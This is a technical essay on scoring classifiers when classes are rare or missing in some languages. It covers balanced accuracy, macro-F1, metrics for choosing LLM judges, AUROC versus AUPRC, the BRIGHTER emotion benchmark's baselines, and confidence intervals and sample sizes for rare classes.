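Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of recall over the classes. With two classes it is (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2, which is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 in both languages. It estimates the chance of a correct answer on an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. It is also what accuracy would be if all classes had the same number of items. A model that ignores the text gets 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three, so the useful range starts at those values, not at zero.

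To compare the scores, Opitz defines five properties. A metric is monotonic if one more correct answer never lowers it and one more error never raises it. It is sensitive to class if its value depends on which class an answer concerns. The other three properties are being a plain average over classes, being unaffected by prevalence, and having a known ceiling for guessing, meaning that no model that ignores the text has an expected score above a fixed value.

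| Score | Monotonic | Sensitive to class | Average over classes | Unaffected by prevalence | Ceiling for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro-F1 | yes | no | no | no | none |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | none |
| Averaged F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/number of classes |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | 1/number of classes |
| Kappa, MCC | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
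| Balanced accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/number of classes |

Macro-F1 misses one property, and it is the one that most people want from it. Competition organisers often justify macro-F1 by saying that all classes have equal weight. Each class does contribute one equal share to the average. But the F1 of a class also depends on how many items the other classes have, as this form of the formula shows:

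F1 = 2 × correct / (items the model puts in the class + items truly in the class).

In B the F1 for "hateful" is 2 × 24 / (121 + 30), where 121 is the number of posts the model labels hateful. Most of these are neutral, and doubling the number of neutral posts in the test would add another 97. The F1 for "hateful" would then fall from 0.32 to 0.19, even though the model treated hateful posts the same way. The formula also shows that a high macro-F1 requires a model to be right often in every class and to use each label about as often as it truly occurs. Opitz suggests that one possible reason for the metric's popularity is that it takes account of both every class and the dataset at hand.

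These differences change the results of real competitions. In a 2017 SemEval task, 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organisers ranked them by balanced accuracy, and two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. Opitz recalculated the ranking with other metrics. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight. It was also the most even, with a recall of 64% to 70% on each of the three classes, whereas one of the winners had 88% on one class and 51% on another. Balanced accuracy hides this unevenness because a high recall on one class can offset a low recall on another. A geometric mean of the recalls gives uneven systems a lower score than balanced accuracy does. Opitz does not name a best metric but suggests publishing the recall of every class when there are few classes.

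### Choosing a judge

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) make a stronger recommendation in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mostly by Meta staff. They study judges, which are classifiers that label the responses of other language models, for example as safe or as violating a policy. They asked which score best identifies a good judge when the aim is to find out which model misbehaves more often.

Their argument begins with what a judge's count contains. It includes the violations that the judge catches and the harmless responses that it wrongly flags:

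measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + FPR × (1 − true prevalence).

The invented classifier, with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1, flags 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 31% of posts in A, close to the true 30%. In B it flags 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 12.1%, about four times the true 3%. The share of posts flagged equals FPR + (recall − FPR) × true prevalence, so the difference between two true prevalences is multiplied by recall − FPR. Here that factor is 0.7, which reduces the true gap of 27 points between A and B to a measured gap of 18.9.

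The factor has a name, Youden's J, after a statistician who proposed it in 1950 for medical tests. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues conclude that balanced accuracy should decide which judge to use. They illustrate this with two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
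| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 for "violation" | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 all favor Judge B, while balanced accuracy favors Judge A. The paper treats Judge A as the correct choice, but a calculation from the published counts makes the two judges look closer. If one model violates the policy in 5% of its responses and another in 10%, Judge A would flag about 17.6% and 20.6% of their responses, and Judge B about 10.0% and 12.4%. The gap is wider with Judge A, but its extra false alarms also make the counts noisier. With 1,000 responses per model, either judge would put the two models in the right order about 96% of the time.

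Balanced accuracy ranks another pair of judges in the paper in the wrong order. One has a recall of 25% and an FPR of 2.5%, and the other has a recall of 20% and no false alarms. Balanced accuracy scores the first higher, 0.61 to 0.60. But if two models had true violation rates of 10% and 20% and each gave 1,000 responses, the first judge would put the models in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and the second about 0.5%. Youden's J measures how much of a true difference between models remains in the count of flagged responses. It doesn't account for the noise in that count, which comes mostly from false alarms when violations are rare.

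Collot and colleagues also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges with randomly chosen error rates. The judge whose counts put the most pairs of models in the right order was the best one for that scenario. The researchers then checked how often each score, computed on a separate labelled set, picked that judge, and how much ranking accuracy was lost when it picked another:

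| Score | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 for "violation" | 61.7% | 0.094 |

In the simulation, balanced accuracy had the smallest loss at every prevalence tested in the labelled set, and accuracy was the worst choice when violations made up 5% or less. But balanced accuracy's lead over macro-F1 was modest, and the scenarios are unlike most real choices because the simulation drew recall and FPR independently from the whole range between 0 and 1. As a result, half of its judges flagged harmless responses more often than violations. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes, with 200 responses per model in the main text and 2,000 in the appendix. The simulation supports balanced accuracy as a default for telling good judges from bad ones, but it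 provides less evidence about comparing two decent judges with different kinds of error.

The argument assumes that a judge has the same recall and FPR for every model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. If error rates can differ this much between two models that answer the same questions, there is little reason to expect them to be equal across languages. A team that uses one classifier to compare the amount of hate speech in several languages would need to measure the classifier's recall and FPR in each language.

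With those two rates, the team can work backwards from the measured prevalence to the true one:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language model judges, with both rates estimated from responses that have gold labels. In B it gives (0.121 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 3%, which is correct. But when a class is rare, a small error in the FPR can greatly change the result. If the team had estimated the FPR as 12% instead of 10%, the result would be 0.15%, a twentieth of the true value. A small J magnifies such errors because the estimator divides by it. In one of the biology comparisons, Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers, and the corrected scores put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

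### Why users care about precision

For a moderator who works through the flagged posts in B, four out of five flags are wrong, and a balanced accuracy of 0.85 gives no hint of it. Consider a stricter model that catches 21 of the 30 hateful posts in B and raises only 10 false alarms:

| Language B | Original model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught, of 30 | 24 | 21 |
| False alarms, of 970 | 97 | 10 |
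| Precision | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| F1 for "hateful" | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most moderation teams would accept missing three more hateful posts to avoid 87 false alarms, especially if a false alarm means deleting a harmless post. The original model still has a slightly higher balanced accuracy, because an FPR of 10% lowers that score by only five points, however many neutral posts the 10% represents. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with a higher balanced accuracy can have a lower precision, and advise readers to look at the confusion matrix as well.

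Real platforms are even less balanced than language B. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) enlarged the HateDay collection and counted hate speech according to Twitter's policy at the time. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that prevalence, about one in 44 of the original model's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, its FPR would have to fall from 10% to about 0.23%, which would raise its balanced accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.90.

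The detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested fell far short of that. Even with the best available detector for each language, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI that returned a single label per tweet, reached high recall only with very low precision. Newer models may make fewer errors, but when hateful tweets are rare, even a small false positive rate can make precision low. Many of the false positives were offensive but not hateful tweets, which made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

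The same detectors were much more useful for ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers who start at the top of the list find far more hate than by reading at random. A detector with low precision can therefore still be useful, but it is unsuitable for deleting posts without human review.

Precision is also hard to compare across test sets. In the first HateDay study, Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. It was 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on representative tweets. Part of that fall would happen to any model, because a detector that sorts posts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that about 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, compared with 0.16% of Nigerian tweets.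 At those rates, 40% on the academic datasets could be little better than random sorting, while 9.4% on the representative tweets would be far better.

When prevalence is similar in two languages, a gap in average precision suggests that the model works better in one of them. The 2026 study found 181 hateful tweets among 30,000 in French and 151 among 30,000 in Turkish. Perspective API, a commercial tool for finding toxic text, was the best detector in both languages, but its average precision was 0.31 in French and 0.02 in Turkish. The difference in prevalence is too small to explain this gap. The more likely reason is that the tool does not officially support Turkish. When prevalence differs between languages, a researcher can recompute precision as if prevalence were the same in all of them.

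### ROC and precision-recall curves

Some detectors give each post a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. Two curves show how such a detector performs at every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the FPR, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers often summarize each curve by the area under it. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random neutral one. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is essentially the average precision from the HateDay study.

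Recall and the FPR do not depend on prevalence, so neither does the ROC curve. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) notes this and calls it somewhat surprising that many people still recommend the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives the usual reason for that advice, which is that ROC curves can look deceptively good when most items are negative. With 970 neutral posts and 30 hateful ones, an FPR of 10% is only a tenth of the way along the ROC curve's horizontal axis, but it means 97 false alarms, more than three times the number of hateful posts.

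McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, examined the common claim that AUPRC is therefore the better score for comparing models on imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make it. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. They then derived how the two areas are related:

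AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all posts flagged)

The formulas for AUROC and AUPRC both average over the hateful posts, using each post's score as the threshold in turn. AUPRC also divides by the share of posts flagged, which is small when the threshold is high, so false alarms near the top of the list lower AUPRC more than those further down. AUROC weights all false alarms equally. For example, swapping a neutral post with a hateful one directly below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more near the top.

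The choice between AUPRC and AUROC therefore depends on which errors matter most. AUPRC suits a task where someone will act on only the highest-scoring items, such as picking a few molecules for a costly laboratory test. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missing a case is the greater danger, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. They respond to the complaint that ROC scores look deceptively good by noting that a score for comparing models needs to rank them correctly, and that how high it looks doesn't matter. This is fair for comparing models, but it doesn't help a platform that has to decide whether any of them is good enough.

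Their last result is the most relevant to multilingual tests. When a test pools two groups and the class of interest is much rarer in one of them, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the group where the class is common. The proof makes the strong assumption that the model's scores are accurate probabilities in the group where the class is rare. In a simulation without a real model, the researchers gave two groups prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever small change raised AUPRC most. The 5% group improved far more, and in one version the ranking of the 1% group got worse. Choosing the changes by AUROC instead improved both groups. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias toward the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence.

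If a team pools posts from languages A and B and keeps whichever version of its hate speech detector has the highest AUPRC, it will tend to favor improvements in A, where hateful posts are ten times as common as in B. Computing AUPRC separately for each language avoids this.

*Reasoning's Razor* recommends measuring recall at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1%, which largely addresses both concerns. Neither recall nor FPR changes with prevalence, and the low FPR focuses the measure on thresholds a moderator could use. However, this measure requires a detector that returns scores, which rules out a language model that answers with one label per post.

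## What happens to a score when a category is missing from one language?

The usual scores rely on a test having at least one item of each class. But in BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset in 28 languages, English has no "disgust" class and Afrikaans has no "surprise" class. The organisers of a large competition built on this data scored every language by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, even though a missing class has no F1 to average. They printed the results for all languages side by side. The score a model can get without reading the texts also differs between languages.

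### Where the texts and labels came from

Muhammad and colleagues collected nearly 100,000 texts from whatever sources were available in each language. The English texts are mostly personal stories from Reddit, the Chinese ones are posts from Weibo, and the Afrikaans ones are speeches. For Algerian Arabic, a native speaker translated Mohammed Dib's novel *La Grande Maison* from French. Annotators wrote most of the Hindi and Marathi sentences themselves, on set topics such as family. The Emakhuwa texts are news headlines translated from the Mozambican Portuguese ones.

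A text in BRIGHTER can have several labels. Annotators rated each emotion from 0 to 3 according to what they thought the speaker felt. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating exceeds 0.5. If no emotion meets both conditions, the text is neutral. Each text had two annotators in Tatar, three in most African languages and between 5 and 30 in English.

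The mix of labels differs greatly between languages. These are shares of the test sets (some rows in the published data do not add up to 100%):

| Language | One emotion | Several emotions | No emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Latin American) | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| English | 39% | 49% | 10% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 52% | 38% | 4% |
| Tatar | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| Emakhuwa | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Ukrainian | 45% | 2% | 53% |

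Muhammad and colleagues attribute the variation to the different text sources. Some of it may reflect how people write in each language, but nobody can separate the two causes when the English text comes from Reddit stories and the Emakhuwa text from headlines.

### Results with eight examples

The team gave five language models eight labelled examples and asked for a final yes or no on one emotion at a time. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest average macro-F1, at 0.50. Its scores ranged from 0.20 in Emakhuwa to 0.80 in Hindi. They were also high in Marathi (0.75) and Russian (0.73), and low in Zulu (0.22), Yorùbá (0.25) and Swahili (0.27).

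The researchers say scores are high in Hindi, Marathi and Tatar because most texts in those languages have a single emotion. That can't be the whole explanation, because hardly any Emakhuwa text has more than one emotion either. Hindi and Marathi annotators wrote sentences to express an emotion, which probably makes the emotion easier to spot than in a headline.

### What a model can score without reading

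A macro-F1 of 0.40 may be good or poor, depending on what a model could get by ignoring the texts. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, propose a standard way to calculate this. They consider models that pick a random share θ of the items and label those positive. For each metric they find the share with the highest expected score, and that score is the baseline. If p is the prevalence of the class, the expected F1 is

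F1 = 2pθ / (p + θ).

This rises with θ, so labeling everything positive is the best choice and gives a baseline of 2p / (1 + p). Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that no other method that ignores the items does better on average, if the items are in random order and the metric does not depend on that order.

In the invented example, the baseline for "hateful" is 0.46 in language A, where prevalence is 30%, and 0.06 in language B, where it is 3%. Part of the gap between the model's F1 of 0.79 in A and 0.32 in B therefore comes from the difference in prevalence.

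The SemEval-2025 Task 11 competition covered 32 languages: the 28 in BRIGHTER plus Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports a "simple majority class baseline" for each language but does not define it. The baseline presumably gives, for each emotion, the answer that is right for most texts, which for most emotions is "absent". For example, *PromotionGo at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Huang and Cui, 2025) reports that over 78% of the Hindi training texts are not labelled "anger". A model that always answers "absent" finds no anger, so its F1 for anger is 0.

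The published "majority" baseline for Tatar, 0.246, is too high to be a true majority baseline. No Tatar test text has more than one emotion, so at most one emotion can be present in more than half of the texts, and a true majority baseline could not exceed 0.15. A model that answers "present" for every emotion in every text would score about 0.25, since the six emotions have an average prevalence of 14% and 2 × 0.143 / 1.143 = 0.25. If we assume that texts with several emotions have two, the same calculation comes within 0.03 of the published baseline in 18 of the 20 languages with published shares, all except Afrikaans and Algerian Arabic. The "majority" baseline is almost certainly the Dutch Draw baseline for F1.

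The calculation also shows that the organisers left "disgust" out of the English average. Averaging over the other five emotions gives about 0.43, close to the published 0.449, while averaging over six with a zero for "disgust" would give 0.36.

### Errors in the baseline table

The organisers printed these baselines twice, once for the track where teams could train on the target language and once for the track where they could not. Both tracks used test sets of the same size, and the two tables agree to within 0.001 except in five languages. The first table lists the second table's English value under German, its Spanish value under English, and its Hausa value under Spanish. The values seem to have shifted by one row, and the published shares of labels support the second table. The two Hindi values differ because two digits are swapped.

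The Romanian score is 0.461 in the first table and 0.652 in the second, and the difference remains unexplained. Other Romanian numbers also call for caution, because BRIGHTER lists identical scores for models trained with and without Romanian data. As printed, the baselines in the first table range from 0.157 in Ukrainian to 0.461 in Romanian.

The organisers also trained a model on each language as a second, harder baseline. They call it RoBERTa, but its scores match those that BRIGHTER gives for RemBERT, a multilingual model. Verma and Adelani (2025), in *McGill-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, who took part in the competition, also call it RemBERT. The table below sets it beside the other results, with the English baseline taken from the second table:

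| Language | Always "present" | Qwen2.5-72B, eight examples | RemBERT, trained on the language | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (five emotions) | 0.449 | 0.557 | 0.708 | 0.823 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.445 | 0.378 | 0.414 | 0.669 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.357 | 0.387 | 0.555 | 0.674 |
| Oromo | 0.232 | not tested | 0.126 | 0.616 |
| Yorùbá | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.092 | 0.461 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.121 | 0.325 |
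| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.163 | 0.404 | 0.459 | 0.548 |
| Ukrainian | 0.157 | 0.548 | 0.535 | 0.726 |

The trained model scores below the "always present" baseline in Oromo, Yorùbá, Emakhuwa and Algerian Arabic. In the track without training data in the target language, it scores below the baseline in 10 of 32 languages, and in Nigerian Pidgin it scores 0.010. Van de Bijl and colleagues consider such a result a major warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing. A model trained on few examples of an emotion often learns to answer "absent" almost every time, which is usually correct but gives an F1 near zero.

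Qwen scores nearly the same in English and Ukrainian, at 0.557 and 0.548. But a model that always answers "present" would score only 0.11 lower than Qwen in English, and 0.39 lower in Ukrainian. One way to adjust for this is to divide the gain over that baseline by the largest possible gain, as Cohen's kappa does with chance agreement. Qwen then gets 0.20 in English and 0.46 in Ukrainian. The best teams' raw scores are 0.10 apart, but their adjusted scores are 0.68 in English and 0.67 in Ukrainian. This adjustment is rough, because prevalence affects F1 in other ways too, but the changes are large enough to show that the raw scores are not on a common scale.

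### Zero divided by zero

When a language has no items in a class, the class's F1 in that language is either undefined or zero. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and with no true items, TP and FN are both zero. If the model never predicts the class, FP is also zero and F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. If the model predicts the class at least once, F1 is zero, regardless of the number of false positives.

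The macro-F1 formula still needs a number for each class. Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic F1 Scores*, for example, write it as a sum over the whole label set, divided by the number of labels. Evaluators fill the gap in several ways. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.60 on each of five emotions, and the sixth never occurs in the language:

| Treatment of the missing class | Model never predicts it | Model predicts it once |
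|---|---|---|
| Count an undefined F1 as 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Count an undefined F1 as 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Leave the class out if its F1 is undefined | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Always leave the class out | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Counting the missing class's F1 as 0 lowers every model's score because of a gap in the data. A perfect model would score 0.83 in a language with five of the six emotions. Counting it as 1 reasonably rewards a model for not predicting a class that isn't there, but a model that never finds any emotion would then score 0.17. A single false alarm among thousands of texts can also lower a score from 0.67 to 0.50. If the class is left out only when its F1 is undefined, a false alarm still lowers the score, though usually by less.

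Software defaults often determine how an undefined F1 is counted. For tasks with several labels per text, the Python library scikit-learn, which many researchers use for these scores, counts it as 0 by default and prints a warning. Users can change the `zero_division` setting to 1, or to "not a number", which leaves the class out of the average. For tasks with one label per text, the library by default averages only over classes that occur in the gold labels or the predictions. A missing class then has no effect unless the model predicts it at least once, in which case it enters the average as 0. Two teams that both report "macro-F1" may therefore have used different methods from the table without knowing it.

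Pries and colleagues give an undefined score the worst value the metric can take, so that no model gains from causing one. They don't always use 0 because it is the best possible score on metrics that measure errors. The false discovery rate, for instance, is the share of flagged items that are wrongly flagged, so a model that flagged nothing would get a perfect score if undefined values were set to 0. Their rule works well when a model could have avoided the undefined case by making a prediction. If the class is missing from the test, no prediction can help, and the rule takes the same sixth off every model's macro-F1. Van de Bijl and colleagues define F1 only for classes with at least one true item, which in effect leaves missing classes out.

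The way a missing category is scored can change a language's rank even when the model's answers stay the same. English ranks ninth of the 28 languages by Qwen's scores if its score is an average over five emotions. If the missing categories ("disgust" in English and "surprise" in Afrikaans) counted as 0, English would rank 16th, and if they counted as 1, it would rank seventh.

The competition avoided the worst of this by leaving disgust out of the English labels. The task page on the SemEval organisers' GitHub site lists only five emotions for English, so English systems could not raise a false alarm on disgust. This approach, shown in the last row of the table, is probably the best choice for ranking teams within a language. However, the benchmark never tests whether a system predicts disgust in English texts that express none. The false positive rate could have measured this, because it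 needs only texts outside the class.

### Comparing languages with different label sets

If a class is missing from the English data and is left out of the English average, the English score is valid but measures a different task. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.60 on each of five emotions in both English and Hindi, and 0.30 on "disgust", which appears only in the Hindi data. Its macro-F1 is 0.60 in English and 0.55 in Hindi, although it is equally good at every emotion the two languages share. If "disgust" were easier than the other emotions, English would have the lower score instead.

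A fairer comparison would average only over the emotions that both languages have. English and Hindi share five, and all 28 languages share four: anger, fear, joy and sadness. This comparison requires the F1 of each emotion in each language, but the results tables of BRIGHTER and the competition give only the averages.

Even the shared labels may not mean quite the same thing. If an English text that expresses only disgust stayed in the dataset, it is labelled either neutral or as a neighbouring emotion, probably anger, which Chochlakis and colleagues give as an example of a label close to disgust. "Anger" could then cover slightly more in English than in Hindi. The effect is probably small, since few English texts expressed disgust.

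Comparing models within one language avoids most of these problems, because the models are scored on the same emotions and have the same baseline. Some comparisons between languages are also valid. Verma and Adelani report that their scores are much worse in under-resourced African and Austronesian languages, at 0.50 or below. Different baselines can't explain the largest of these gaps. Yorùbá and Ukrainian have almost the same baseline, 0.165 and 0.157, and both have six emotions, yet Qwen scores 0.25 in Yorùbá and 0.55 in Ukrainian. However, the Yorùbá texts are news and the Ukrainian ones are tweets.

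The cleanest comparison is between Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, because the texts are the same headlines in both languages, with the same six emotions and the same baseline of 0.163. Qwen scores 0.404 in Portuguese and 0.204 in Emakhuwa, and the trained model scores 0.459 and 0.121. Apart from any flaws in the translation, only the language can explain these gaps.

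## How many examples of a rare category does a test need?

Chance affects a benchmark's scores even when the benchmark has every class in every language. In the invented example, the model catches 24 of the 30 hateful posts in language B, a recall of 80%. With 30 other hateful posts from the same source, it might have caught 21 or 27. This uncertainty depends on the number of hateful posts, not on the 970 neutral ones.

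In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar items. Someone who cares only about these 30 posts can treat the 80% as nearly exact, since the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same way on another run. A moderator who wants to know how the model will treat next month's posts needs the generalized accuracy, which the calculations below concern.

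### Confidence intervals for recall

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The best-known formula assumes that the error follows a normal distribution. If a model catches a share p of n hateful posts, the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This works well for large n, but with 4 posts caught out of 5 it runs up to 115%. The Wilson interval stays within the possible range:

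(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For 24 of 30 this comes to 0.766 ± 0.139. The table compares the two formulas at the same measured recall of 80%.

| Hateful posts caught | Wilson interval | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 37.6% to 96.4% | 44.9% to 115.1% |
| 24 of 30 (language B) | 62.7% to 90.5% | 65.7% to 94.3% |
| 240 of 300 (language A) | 75.1% to 84.1% | 75.5% to 84.5% |

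The confidence interval for recall narrows roughly with the square root of the number of hateful posts, so halving its width takes about four times as many. A large benchmark can still give a wide interval if the class is rare. HateDay's 20,000 Indonesian tweets include about 60 hateful ones, and if a model caught 48 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 68% to 88%.

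Accuracy in language B is much more certain, at 90% give or take two points, because it uses all 1,000 posts. Balanced accuracy gives half its weight to recall on hateful posts, and about 98% of its sampling variance comes from those 30 posts. Collot and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy, acknowledge that it can be volatile when there are many classes and the rare ones have few or unreliable labels.

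### A perfect score on a small class

If a model catches all 30 hateful posts in a test, the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of zero width at 100%, as if the model could never miss one. The rule of three gives a better estimate. After n tries without a failure, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 10% here.

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n tries, which is (1 − f)ⁿ if the true failure rate is f. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. For 30 posts, this gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%.

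A model that misses one hateful post in ten could therefore still get a perfect score on 30 of them. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 hateful posts and no misses. At 3% prevalence this means collecting 10,000 posts, and at the Indonesian rate of 0.3% it means 100,000.

### The bootstrap

Many evaluation tools compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap. For a test of n items, the tool draws n items at random from the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes the score on the items drawn. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The method is popular because it works for any score, including macro-F1.

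The bootstrap can mislead badly when a category has only a handful of items, because it draws new samples only from items already in the test. If a model caught all five hateful posts, every new sample shows a recall of 100%, and the interval has zero width. A model with a true recall of 80% catches all five in a third of tests (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the bootstrap interval misses the true value in all of those, although a 95% interval should miss only 5% of the time. New samples can also contain no items from a class. With three hateful posts in a test of 1,000, about 5% of the samples contain none, which leaves recall undefined (0/0).

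Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to check several methods of computing confidence intervals. One was the normal formula, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). They chose 100 true success rates at random and generated 200 test results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Both the normal formula and the bootstrap produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 items, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

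The Wilson interval came close to its target at every size, and so did a Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updates on the test results. For 4 successes out of 5, the Bayesian interval is 36% to 96%. The Bayesian approach also handles F1, for which the bootstrap also fell short. The program draws thousands of confusion matrices that are plausible given the observed one and computes F1 for each. For "hateful" in language B, this gives a range of about 0.23 to 0.42 around the measured 0.32.

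Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of examples, but note that a large dataset doesn't justify using it on a small part of the data. They make this argument about subtasks, but it applies equally to a rare class.

### Comparing two models

Suppose one model has a true recall of 80% and another 70%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference like this one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If each model gets its own sample, the number of hateful posts needed per model is

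n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference between recalls of 80% and 70% takes about 290 hateful posts for each model, since n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. At 3% prevalence, finding 290 hateful posts means collecting about 9,700 posts for each model.

Testing both models on the same posts requires far fewer posts. Kotawala (2026) gives the formula for this case in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. It subtracts 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) from the sum in the numerator, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' successes. If ρ is 0.5, about 147 hateful posts are enough, or 4,900 posts in total, compared with 19,400 for separate samples.

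Testing both models on the same posts requires fewer posts because those that are easy or hard for both models add noise when each model has its own sample. With shared posts, only those that one model catches and the other misses help to tell the models apart. Of the 147 posts, the better model would catch about 22 that the worse one misses, and the worse one would catch about 7 that the better one misses. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, compares these two numbers.

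The next table shows the smallest drop from 80% recall that a test detects with 80% power. The numbers for 30 posts are approximate because the formulas assume larger samples.

| Hateful posts in the test | Posts to collect at 3% prevalence | Separate samples | Same posts (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 33 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 3,300 | 18 points | 12 points |
| 290 | 9,700 | 10 points | 7 points |
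| 1,000 | 33,000 | 5 points | 4 points |

AfriHate's minimum of 100 test tweets per class is enough to detect a gap of about 12 points between two models tested on the same tweets, but too few to detect most of the smaller gaps that researchers care about.

Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. If two models are each tested on a separate sample of 30 hateful posts and the true gap between them is 10 points, the measured gap is statistically significant only if it is about 22 points or more, which happens in roughly 15% of tests. A team that reported only its significant results would report more than twice the true gap.

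When no more posts are available, a tester can have the models label each one several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap between models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repeated answers reduce only the randomness in how a model responds, not the uncertainty about which posts were in the test.

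### What the studies found in real benchmarks

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined published comparisons on GLUE, then the main set of English language-understanding tests, and estimated that only 46% had adequate statistical power. WNLI, the smallest GLUE dataset, has 147 test items, so a comparison on it could reliably detect only gains of about 5.3 points or more over the best model. The papers that claimed an improvement on WNLI reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

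Miller, who works at Anthropic, suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. He bases this on detecting a gap of 3 points, under assumptions that include scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Right-or-wrong scores vary more, so they require more examples. To tell a recall of 80% from 77% on the same posts, a test would need about 1,470 hateful posts if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. If 3% of posts are hateful, that means about 49,000 posts in total.

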